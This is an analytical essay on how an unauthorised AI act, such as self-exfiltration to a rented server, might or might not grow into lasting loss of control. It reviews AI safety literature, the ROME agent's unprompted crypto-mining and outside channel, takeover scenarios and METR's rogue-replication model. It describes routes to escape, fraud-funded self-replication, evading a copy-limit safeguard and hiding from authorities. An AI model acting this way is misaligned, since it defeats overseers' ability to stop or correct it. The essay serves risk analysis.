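# From a single opportunistic AI act to lasting loss of control

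## The difference between one unauthorised act and lasting loss of control

In the literature on AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no ready way to regain it. The familiar worry is about an AI with a plan to take over. But an AI system might also take a single unauthorised action because a chance came up during an ordinary task, with no plan for what comes afterwards. AI systems have already done minor things of this sort, which raises the question of how much more has to happen before anyone is in lasting danger.

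Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work on a long computation, on a machine that is due to shut down overnight. The agent can use a payment account and read the files that make up its own model. Without permission, it rents a server from a hosting firm and copies itself there. It then finishes the computation and sends back the result. The task is over, but a copy of the company's AI remains on a machine that the company does not control.

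If an AI is copied to a rented machine and nothing else happens, the rent runs out and the hosting firm lets the machine to another customer. For the danger to last, the copy has to keep running with something to do, someone or something has to keep paying for it, and it has to survive being discovered. Failing that, the files have to reach a person who will run them. Copying doesn't guarantee any of this. Follow-through here means everything that must happen after the first act for its effects to last and grow, and an act can be alarming without any follow-through.

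### What an escaped copy consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. Weights stored on a disk are a file that does nothing by itself. Whoever has a copy and enough computing power, or "compute" (chips, software and data centres), can run the model without its developer's permission or monitoring. Researchers call it self-exfiltration when an AI copies its own weights to hardware outside its developer's control.

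One set of weights can run as thousands of separate processes at once. Each process is a copy, or instance, of the model, with its own task and context. The context is the text the copy works from: its instructions, what it has done so far, and the results it has received. Two copies have the same weights but may have no information about each other's work.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then proposes the next action. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a commercial system that separates the loop from the workspace where the model's code runs and from a stored log of everything that has happened. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the workspace fails, the system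 can build another. The log must be kept outside the model because the context is limited in length and does not carry over between sessions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as writing that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before".

If the agent on the rented server copies its weights, a new copy started from that file would have the model's skills and whatever tendencies training gave it, but no record of its task or why the file is there unless notes or a log were copied too. An agent that does bring its log is more robust than it looks, because the work can continue even if nearly every other part fails.

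### Acts, processes and positions

The server story is an example of opportunistic defection, an unauthorised act that an AI takes because a chance arises and not as a step in a standing plan. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a real example from the training of ROME, a coding agent. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, and the developers first took them for an ordinary break-in or a misconfiguration. But the violations recurred across training runs, and when the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency. In one instance it had also opened a channel from the company's cloud to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was needed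 for its assigned tasks.

The developers interpret this as a side effect of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The recurring violations coincided with particular episodes, which suggests that the agent did something similar anew each time, rather than that one process kept running between episodes.

The channel to the outside machine is more interesting than the mining because it could have become a foothold, meaning access or resources that an AI still holds after the act that gained them. A password that still works or a server with rental time left is a foothold, but chips that an agent uses only until its job ends are not.

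Unlike a foothold, which can lie idle, a rogue deployment is by definition running. METR is a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report concludes that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. The ROME episodes probably fall outside the definition because, although the mining was unauthorised, the agent doing it was part of a training run that its developers had started and could stop.

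Durable loss of control goes well beyond a single unauthorised act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, reserves "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) uses nearly the same test, "no clear path to regaining control". "Durable" adds only that the condition persists despite people's efforts to end it.

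People arguing about escaped AI tend to conflate three things: an act that cannot be undone, a process that keeps going, and a position from which humans cannot recover. These occur separately more often than one might expect.

Bengio and colleagues call the release of a model's weights irreversible, because there is no way to recall every download. Yet developers publish weights on purpose, and the world has not lost control of AI each time they do. Self-exfiltration may be irreversible in the same sense, if the developer can never be sure that no copy remains. But permanently losing control of a copy of the weights is different from permanently losing control of AI, and anyone who argues that the first leads to the second has to explain how.

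An AI agent can keep itself running through a series of acts that are each fully reversible. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points to the projects Conway and Moltbook as signs that existing agents can already earn money, through cryptocurrency transfers, to keep themselves running. Each of these payments is small and can be stopped. Such agents have shown that they can persist when nobody objects, which is much easier than persisting when people are determined to remove them.

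Whether people can recover control depends at least as much on them as on the AI. It depends on what they can still detect, what they can switch off without unacceptable harm, and what they can replace. People can lose control permanently even if no AI escapes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control gradually weakens.

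### How severe, and how hard to stop

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, make the most detailed attempt to grade these outcomes. They found that existing definitions of loss of control varied too much to use, so they turned to the scenarios people have in mind when using the phrase. They reviewed 130 works and extracted 40 scenarios, 12 of which had enough detail to estimate the economic damage.

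They compare the scenarios on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from taking further harmful actions and halting the harmful process it has already started. Deleting an AI that has started a bank run would stop the AI but not the run. They liken interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes midway. Standing the fallen dominoes back up would correspond to undoing harm already done, and persistence does not measure how hard that is.

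The result is a scale with three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They do not count Deviation as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
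- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all four are human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded is a sum of money. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjust this for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They then turn the estimated damage *D*, in dollars, into a score from 0 to 100:

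score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $550 trillion scores 100, the $1.4 billion threshold scores about 62, and each tenfold increase in damage adds a little under 7 points.

Stix and colleagues openly state that they had no separate way to quantify persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal of their graph. They argue that the two measures are nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted, and that may be right, since a war or a pandemic that lasts longer does cost more. But this works badly for an escaped AI. A few hundred copies could run for years on rented machines, do very little damage, and reappear whenever someone removes them. The dollar threshold would class this as Deviation, but the verbal definition of Deviation excludes it because it is not easy to contain. The verbal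 definitions are the better guide here, with severity and persistence judged separately.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, defines loss of control differently in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in early 2026. Under its definition, control is lost when an AI system diverges so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. This definition sets no minimum level of damage, and the party that loses control is the system's operator, whereas Apollo's scale concerns nations and humanity. It also covers whether the outcomes can be undone, which the domino image leaves out. Read literally, the definition comes close to including a wiped database with no backup.

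The Institute also has six warning levels, but they rise mainly with the evidence. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research settings, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Only at level 5 have the means of control been fundamentally compromised, so that corrections no longer work. A small incident can therefore qualify for one of the Institute's warning levels while falling far below Apollo's threshold. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute lists the 2026 break-in by an OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a clear instance of "unauthorized resource acquisition", one of its seven indicators.

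The law has not settled where the difference lies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues point out that on a literal reading this already happens whenever a model cheats on a test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither the Code nor California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives a definition complete enough to apply in practice. The uncertainty also affects emergency planning. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

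### Four hard cases

Computing power taken for one job is the easiest of the four cases. An agent uses idle chips without permission, finishes its task, and the process ends, leaving someone to pay for the computing time. This is Deviation on Apollo's scale, and it stays there unless the agent leaves behind something that still works, such as an account or an open channel. It matters mostly as evidence. Stix and colleagues allow that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse, and an agent that takes chips for a harmless job has at least shown that lacking permission did not stop it.

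Stolen weights that nobody runs are the reverse case, because the act may be impossible to undo but no process is running. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They expect stolen weights to carry much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation to protect and can strip out the safeguards. The danger therefore comes from whoever holds the file. The case doesn't quite fit what Apollo Research's summary of the *Playbook* (2025) calls a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could independently acquire, enough resources and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a Bounded or Strict event, because an idle file can't acquire anything. The case is awkward because a file, unlike a rented server, lasts for as long as someone keeps it, although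 an old model presumably becomes less formidable as newer ones overtake it.

One copy with a week of paid server time has a foothold and, if nobody knows about it, counts as a very small rogue deployment. It has done almost no harm, but Apollo's degrees describe outcomes, and the outcome is still undecided. Much depends on what is in the copy's context. A myopic agent, whose aims stop at the present task, has nothing left to do once the task is finished, and its server time expires. An agent with a stable goal, which it and its later copies keep across time and changed circumstances, could spend the week looking for money to pay for the next one. An agent without such a goal could do the same if leftover instructions told it to keep the server running. These agents might look identical from the outside on the first day. This is a reason to act early, while one call to the hosting firm can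 shut the copy down. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The hardest case to classify is a population of AI copies that regrows after each cleanup. A takedown removes running copies, or the accounts, machines and money they depend on. In this case, every takedown removes the copies it targets, but a month later there are as many as before. Researchers call this pattern rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control acquire resources, make more copies and avoid shutdown. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become something like an invasive species in cyberspace. The comparison is apt, and partly reassuring, because people live with many invasive species, despite the damage they cause, without having lost control of their countries.

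A population like this is clearly a process that keeps going against opposition, but the closest precedent in Apollo's classification suggests that people could often recover from it. Stix and colleagues discuss a RAND scenario in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. People pull the systems offline, the AI "resists removal", and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues class the scenario as Bounded because people do regain control. A regrowing population would also be Bounded once its damage was large enough. To become Strict, it would have to do harm on a wholly different scale that no later effort could halt, and regrowth alone does not cause such harm. A population that only returns to its previous size is a continuing burden, but the problem is much more serious if it comes back larger each time or holds something people cannot do without, even if no single copy is more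 capable than the one on the rented server.

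## The steps that must follow the first act

To become impossible to dislodge, the copy on the rented server must keep its foothold, obtain more computing power, pay for it, survive discovery, grow, and turn its size into power that people cannot take back. These six steps need not happen in strict order, and some routes cover several at once. On the researcher Ajeya Cotra's route through an AI company, for example, the company supplies the chips and pays the electricity bill.

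Much of this could happen through people's actions or inertia, so even an AI with no plan might get much further than its own efforts would take it.

### What each step requires

An AI needs to gain access only once, but by default it will lose that access unless someone or something keeps renewing it. Passwords change, rentals end, machines crash, and people occasionally delete old accounts. Access often persists through inertia, because companies keep paying for servers they have forgotten about and subscriptions renew automatically until the card expires. A stored copy of the AI's weights is even easier to keep.

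One machine can run only so many copies of an AI, so the AI needs more chips to do more than persist. It also needs them to replace any machine it loses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2022) lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways to get them. A human accomplice could save the AI this work by running its weights on hardware they already own. An agent can also be a small program that queries a model somebody else runs. Such an agent needs almost no hardware of its own, but the model's operator can cut it off.

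The AI needs money for as long as its copies run. Carlsmith's options for raising it include theft, investment, selling goods and services, and gaining influence over rich people. The AI would not have to pay for stolen chips, but it would have to hide from their owner, which makes survival harder. Here, too, people might help, because the copies earn money for them or because they are curious to see what happens.

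Surviving discovery is the step that leaves the least room for bad luck, because defenders can keep trying and need to succeed only once against an AI with a single copy. If, for illustration, that copy had a 95% chance of surviving each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting a year and about a 0.2% chance of lasting ten. Spare copies improve these odds, but how much depends on whether the AI can make them faster than people remove them.

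An AI might survive by hiding. Carlsmith asks how long it could hide its activities, and from whom, when governments, banks and AI labs may all be watching. But an AI might also operate in the open, because some people support it or because removing it would be too disruptive. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with so many back-up copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet. Other people's inaction can also help it survive. A company may keep quiet about a break-in, and a hosting firm may not look closely at a customer who pays on time.

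Growth can mean replication, which METR divides into finer stages, or greater ability. A thousand copies of a model may do far more work than one, but they have only that model's skills. Becoming more capable takes computing power, data and a lot of trial and error, some of it in the physical world. Carlsmith notes that if training the model took enormous resources, improving it could take even more. Again, people might do this part. If a developer publishes a better model or somebody leaks one, escaped agents could switch to it without doing any research.

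An AI that has scaled up would still have to turn that scale into lasting power, because servers alone, however many, do not give it power over people. It would have to control something that people cannot or dare not switch off. Carlsmith's possible examples include automated factories and electricity grids, human labour, political influence, new technology and the capacity for mass destruction. The AI would then have to keep this power, which may get easier over time if people lose the means to resist.

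An AI might not have to seize influence, because people might give it some. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, and doubts that everyone could resist giving them real influence. Those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their competitors. Even if the chimpanzees were well contained and cooperative at the start, they could get opportunities to take power as people used them for more tasks.

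### Carlsmith's scaling premise

Most of Carlsmith's report is about why AI systems might seek power and why people might deploy them anyway. The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

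1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, once deployed, will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
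5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise.

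Premise 5 is the scaling premise. The words "in aggregate" mean that no single AI has to take control. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave humans powerless, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human institution rules the world.

Carlsmith's 40% estimate weighs reasons for and against expecting permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering everyone. An AI's success also depends on the opposition it meets, and by then the defenders would have AI of their own. People might respond to a disaster by recalling products, passing laws or banning whole classes of system, and Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power. On the other hand, if power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage,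 people have failed to heed many warnings, and Carlsmith thinks things would look dire by then.

The warnings might not be enough, partly because people may correct the behaviour they can see without correcting its cause. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. More capable systems are also better at judging which attempts would fail, so there could be fewer incidents even as the danger grew. And cautious companies can lose business to reckless ones. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

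The main objection to the premise is that trying to get power is a long way from getting and keeping it. Carlsmith largely agrees, and calls the step from one to the other "non-trivial". If a lab notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the AI down. An AI that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers is much harder to deal with, but people might still contain it after serious harm. They might also end up sharing power with it or confining it to a limited domain. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would keep getting chances to do so. This argument depends on the assumption that the AI has long-term goals.

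The scaling premise also has little direct support. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the leading arguments rest on the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. They use this idea to argue that some misaligned AIs (those whose aims differ from what people intended) will seek power, and that it is hard to build useful AIs that won't. Neither claim shows that an AI would succeed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premise as the claim that misaligned power-seeking "will lead to permanent human disempowerment". This wording makes the gap easy to miss because it omits the steps in between.

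The 40% doesn't apply to an opportunistic act either. Carlsmith's premise applies only after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and a copy with a week of server time is far from that point. The 65% for premise 4 covers everything that all deployed systems might do by 2070, so it doesn't give the probability that one stray copy would get that far.

### What a long chain does to the odds

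A long chain of necessary steps sounds reassuring. If each of the six has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. (All the probabilities in the rest of this passage, apart from those credited to Carlsmith or Alexander, are made up to show how the arithmetic works. They are not estimates.)

In his *Book Review* (2025) of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander considers a version of this argument. Smarter-than-human AI may take many years to arrive, more years to spread through the economy, and still more to become stronger than people, so the danger might be a century away. Alexander calls this objection reasonable, but thinks it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within the next decade. He doesn't calculate the figure, which depends a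 great deal on whether the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose that in 40% of possible worlds every step has a 90% chance, perhaps because the AI is very capable or because nobody is watching properly. In the other 60%, every step has a chance of about 23%. Each step still has an average chance of 50%:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.233 ≈ 0.5

But the chance of completing the chain is much higher than before:

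0.4 × 0.9⁶ + 0.6 × 0.233⁶ ≈ 0.21

So the answer rises from 1.6% to about 21%, even though each step looks the same when examined on its own. Almost all of the 21% comes from the worlds that favour the AI.

Success at some of these steps probably makes success at others more likely. Carlsmith points out that an AI that is very good at breaking into computers can use the same skill to get chips, money and information. Poor monitoring would also help it at nearly every stage. But some steps make others harder. A large operation is harder to hide than a small one, and factories and laboratories are hard to hide at any size. An AI could survive by staying small, but it would then make little progress towards taking over.

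Correlation also changes what people should conclude from a partial success. In the example with two kinds of world, once an AI has completed two steps, the chance that this is one of the favourable worlds rises from 40% to about 91%. The chance that it completes the other four is then roughly 60%, compared with about 6% if the steps were independent. Small incidents are therefore worth taking seriously even when they do no harm, because they are evidence about the steps that haven't happened yet.

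Carlsmith worries about a related mistake in estimating. When people assign a probability to a late premise, they should assume that all the earlier ones have come true, but they may not imagine this vividly enough. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises automatically lowers the overall estimate. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The conclusion can also come true even if some of the premises are false, because something else may bring it about.

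As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with only three premises, and again with the premises reversed to predict a good outcome. Both versions gave about the same answer, though Carlsmith admits to being used to the original six premises by then. Merging premises doesn't solve the problem, because a single broad premise can still require several things to happen. Carlsmith's sensitivity tests are more informative. Low estimates for every premise gave an overall probability of around 1%, and high estimates gave around 40%.

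Repetition also weakens the comforting argument. Suppose each attempt at the whole chain has a 0.1% chance of success, and there are a thousand independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Companies run thousands of copies of the same model, so a thousand attempts isn't many.

However, the attempts would hardly be independent, because the same model would make many of them, with the same weaknesses, against defences that share flaws. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 1% chance in 10% of worlds and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is only about 10%. Correlation between attempts therefore makes it less likely that any of them succeeds, even though correlation between the steps of one attempt helps the AI.

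People can also use failed attempts to improve their defences, but only if they discover the failures and fix the weaknesses before an attempt succeeds. Opportunistic acts may be especially useful to learn from, because an AI that acts on impulse is less likely to have prepared a way to hide what it did.

### How four stories get past the first act

Several writers have described all or most of a takeover in enough detail to show which steps they thought they had to explain. Their stories are useful because a plot has to get from one event to the next, so readers can see where a writer moves on without explaining how. The stories are not evidence that any step would succeed.

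*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. Early in 2027, its safety team finds that one of them, Agent-2, might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped. How well it would do after a few weeks is "unknown and in doubt", and the story never shows this because Agent-2 doesn't escape. Instead, China steals its weights and uses the model for its own research.

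Agent-4, the model that turns against its makers, doesn't try to escape either, because OpenBrain already runs and pays for 300,000 copies of it and even puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The scenario describes one step in detail, which is surviving discovery. Researchers gather inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against them, while a rival is only two months behind. A committee must then decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and within a few years Agent-4's successors control the economy and the armed forces, much of it with official permission. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

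The plot assumes that Agent-4 can give its successor exactly the goals it wants, though its makers could not do the same with Agent-4. It also requires Agent-4 to have a stable goal, but not in every copy. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens routinely in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence for much the same reasons that human organisations do. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes another assumption, that one company dominates the American race. There, OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

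*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's alternative to *AI 2027*, starts with an escape that never happens in the original. It branches off in mid-2026, when a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with instructions to make money and copy itself, often supplying cryptocurrency to get it started. In the story, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

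The *Timeline* explains in detail how the AIs get money and computing power and how they grow, with people helping at every stage. One cloud provider suspects that some of its customers are copies of Agent-2. Someone there extracts the weights and sells access to them rather than telling the authorities, who would probably confiscate the model without compensation. Soon most of the rogue AIs are running on the better model. Governments introduce strict identity checks for anyone who rents computing power, but many of the AIs get around the checks, some by paying people to help.

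In this story, about 70% of the AIs in the first wave are trying to earn money, mostly for the people who deployed them. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims, and 3% are trying to cause destruction. The story largely assumes that the AIs survive. Governments can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they target the most harmful copies, and the total number keeps rising.

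The rogue AIs, a million escaped copies with different aims, don't take over. The trouble they cause pushes the United States and China to cooperate more closely, and the story ends with a negotiated balance between two halves of the world, overseen by superintelligent AIs bound by treaty. How much control people still have at that point is debatable, but the escaped copies don't determine it.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite approach in the middle section of their book. In their scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it on 200,000 chips at once to solve difficult mathematics problems. During the run, Sable decides to escape human control. After Galvanic releases a smaller version to the public, some copies of that version begin to work together. They get the weights out of the company, steal cryptocurrency, and rent computers to run a large, unmonitored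 Sable that coordinates the rest.

Sable then recruits people, sabotages rival developers and causes a pandemic. Governments and companies give it huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and let AI take over the work of people who are sick. Every step of the chain appears in this plot, and the expansion after the escape gets the most attention. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have improved itself straight to superintelligence, which would have made most of these steps unnecessary.

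Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects mainly to what happens before the escape. Sable depends on a new technique called "parallel scaling", which lets a single mind become much smarter by running on more chips. Alexander thinks this is an extra assumption that changes the story from one where competing AIs improve gradually to one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. The criticism is fair about speed, since the technique gives people almost no time to notice anything wrong.

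AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video retelling replaces the single mind with many separate copies and has Sable, the AI, reason in ordinary text, as current models do. It argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. A scenario with separate copies, though, has to explain why they all keep working towards the same end.

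At this stage, Sable needs stable goals more than any other AI in these stories does. It influences its further training so that later versions will share its goals, and it interferes when Galvanic produces a smaller successor. It even delays becoming superintelligent because it isn't sure that the result would still have the same goals. Without that concern for its future goals, its many operations would have no common purpose, and there would be no particular reason for the pandemic to lead to a permanent loss of human control.

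A story from the time of the first GPT-4 agents begins without this kind of planner. Open-source developers build an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and tools, and give it the goal of raising its average score on a set of tests. They include a safeguard to stop it from running more than one copy of itself, but the agent treats the resulting error as a bug and gets another model to help fix it. The next day the server is full of copies. A developer switches it off, but results keep coming in because other copies are running elsewhere.

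Most of the later steps consist of the AI's copies surviving and multiplying, which requires no foresight. The copies differ slightly, so when people write programs to detect and delete them, the ones that are hardest to recognise survive and multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Soon the copies are competing for computing power and disrupting banks, supply chains and the electricity supply.

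The plot depends on self-improvement carrying the agents much further than their makers expected, and the story describes this part as unsupported speculation. The ending also requires something more than selection. The blackouts hurt the agents too, so one of the most powerful agents works out a strategy for restoring order and winning human support. Desperate people do what it asks, and it ends up in control of most technical infrastructure. It is probably still trying to raise its test score at the end, but it now has a long-term plan for doing so, and the story does not explain how it became capable of such planning.

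## The rogue replication threat model

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR examine whether a population of escaped AIs could really grow and cause serious harm. In their account, the weights of a capable model get loose, agents running on those weights obtain money and computing power, their numbers grow, the authorities fail to shut them down, and serious harm follows. They found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. They nevertheless gave low priority to a safety threshold specifically for replication, a choice explained by what METR had originally wanted from the idea.

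### How replication became something to measure

METR was still called ARC Evals when it began this work. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, as the ability to do all of the following without human help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
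- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

An AI can meet this definition without being able to steal its own weights. Kinniment and colleagues left that ability out because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after somebody leaked or stole the model. A thief could also retrain the model and bring out more of its abilities.

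The definition also doesn't require an agent to want to replicate. The researchers built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks that they considered easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest ones. If an agent refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the agent agreed to make a plan, and the agent usually continued. In one run, where the task was to trick a student (who had consented to the test) into giving up a password, the agent refused ten times, or in about 6% of its actions. Overriding refusals is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show whether an escaped agent would choose to replicate.

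Replication interested these researchers largely because it would make risk harder to estimate. An evaluator can estimate a rough upper limit on what one copy of a model could do in an afternoon. This is much harder for thousands or millions of copies running for several years, during which they could pay for more copies and faster hardware, retrain themselves, and possibly train more advanced successors.

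In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, July 2024), Barnes adds that such a population could search for its own hidden abilities more thoroughly than any evaluator had. If testers had concluded that a model could not design a biological weapon, that conclusion would be far less reassuring once the model had billions of dollars and many copies that could keep trying.

AI companies used similar concepts under other names. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's concept with OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation", and notes that METR's concept inspired Anthropic's. The concepts differ in scope, but self-replication is a core ability in all of them.

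### From loose weights to a large population

In its 2024 threat model, METR turns this list of abilities into a sequence of events. The sequence begins when an AI's weights leave its developer's control, which can happen if the developer publishes them, someone steals them, or the AI copies itself out. An opportunistic defection could start the sequence but isn't necessary, because publication and theft don't depend on the AI's aims.

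*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes this furthest, arguing that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. It cites as a precedent ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but somebody could tell a more capable agent to "survive and spread". That agent would have a far-reaching aim, given to it by a person, but it would still have to succeed for control to be lost.

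The next stage is earning income. Clymer and colleagues looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. They estimated that agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The estimate assumes that the agents could compete with human criminals, and it is based on the 2024 market. Banks and companies might become much harder to defraud once they knew that AIs were committing this fraud on a large scale.

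With $200 million, the agents could rent about 23,000 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models, for a full year. This assumes a price of $1 an hour per GPU, a round figure used in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). An operation of that size would be very large for a criminal enterprise but small for an AI company.

An agent can earn money because a person told it to, even if it doesn't want to spread. But a myopic agent, such as the copy with a week of server time, would stop once it finished its task.

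Growth is more demanding. Suppose that a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns *r* dollars an hour, and that the copies spend everything they earn on running more copies. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the population after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *r*ᵗ

Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and all earnings go to running copies. If each copy earns $1.01 an hour, the population doubles about every 70 hours. If each earns $0.99, it halves about every 69 hours. These earnings are invented, and the calculation ignores any effort to remove the copies. The agents might be equally determined to spread in both cases, but their numbers still shrink if they earn less than they cost to run.

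The formula also assumes that the copies put all their earnings into growth. If the person who launched them takes a fifth of the revenue, each copy must earn $1.25 an hour just to keep the population steady. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, the alternative to *AI 2027*, the AIs that send money to the people who deployed them still outnumber the others, partly because they started with money from those people and partly because they concentrate on earning. Such an agent can follow a person's instructions and still be outside anyone's control, because the person may have no way to call it back.

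The agents' earnings would probably fall as their population grew, because they would be competing for the same victims and freelance jobs. Companies would also be running similar AIs legally, and competition between them would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of computing power. Escaped agents that sold honest work might then earn barely enough to cover their computing costs. Theft and fraud would avoid this problem but give the police a reason to look for the agents. Segerie, who is much more worried about replication than most, expects the number of copies to level off.

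Whether a population can grow when only some of its agents happen to replicate depends on what the new copies inherit. Suppose one agent in a hundred replicates by chance, and its successors are no more likely to replicate than it was. For the population to grow, that agent would have to leave more than a hundred successors before its server time ran out. But if it passes on the notes or instructions that led it to replicate, most of its successors may do the same. A rare accident could then start a population in which replication is normal, even though the weights never changed.

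### Hiding, and doing harm

The authorities would presumably try to shut these agents down. Clymer and colleagues think they would struggle, because the agents could run on many separate, hidden clusters of machines, and finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. They think agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of their clusters. This argument depends heavily on the agents' competence, and whether they could stay hidden from a determined opponent over time is a separate question.

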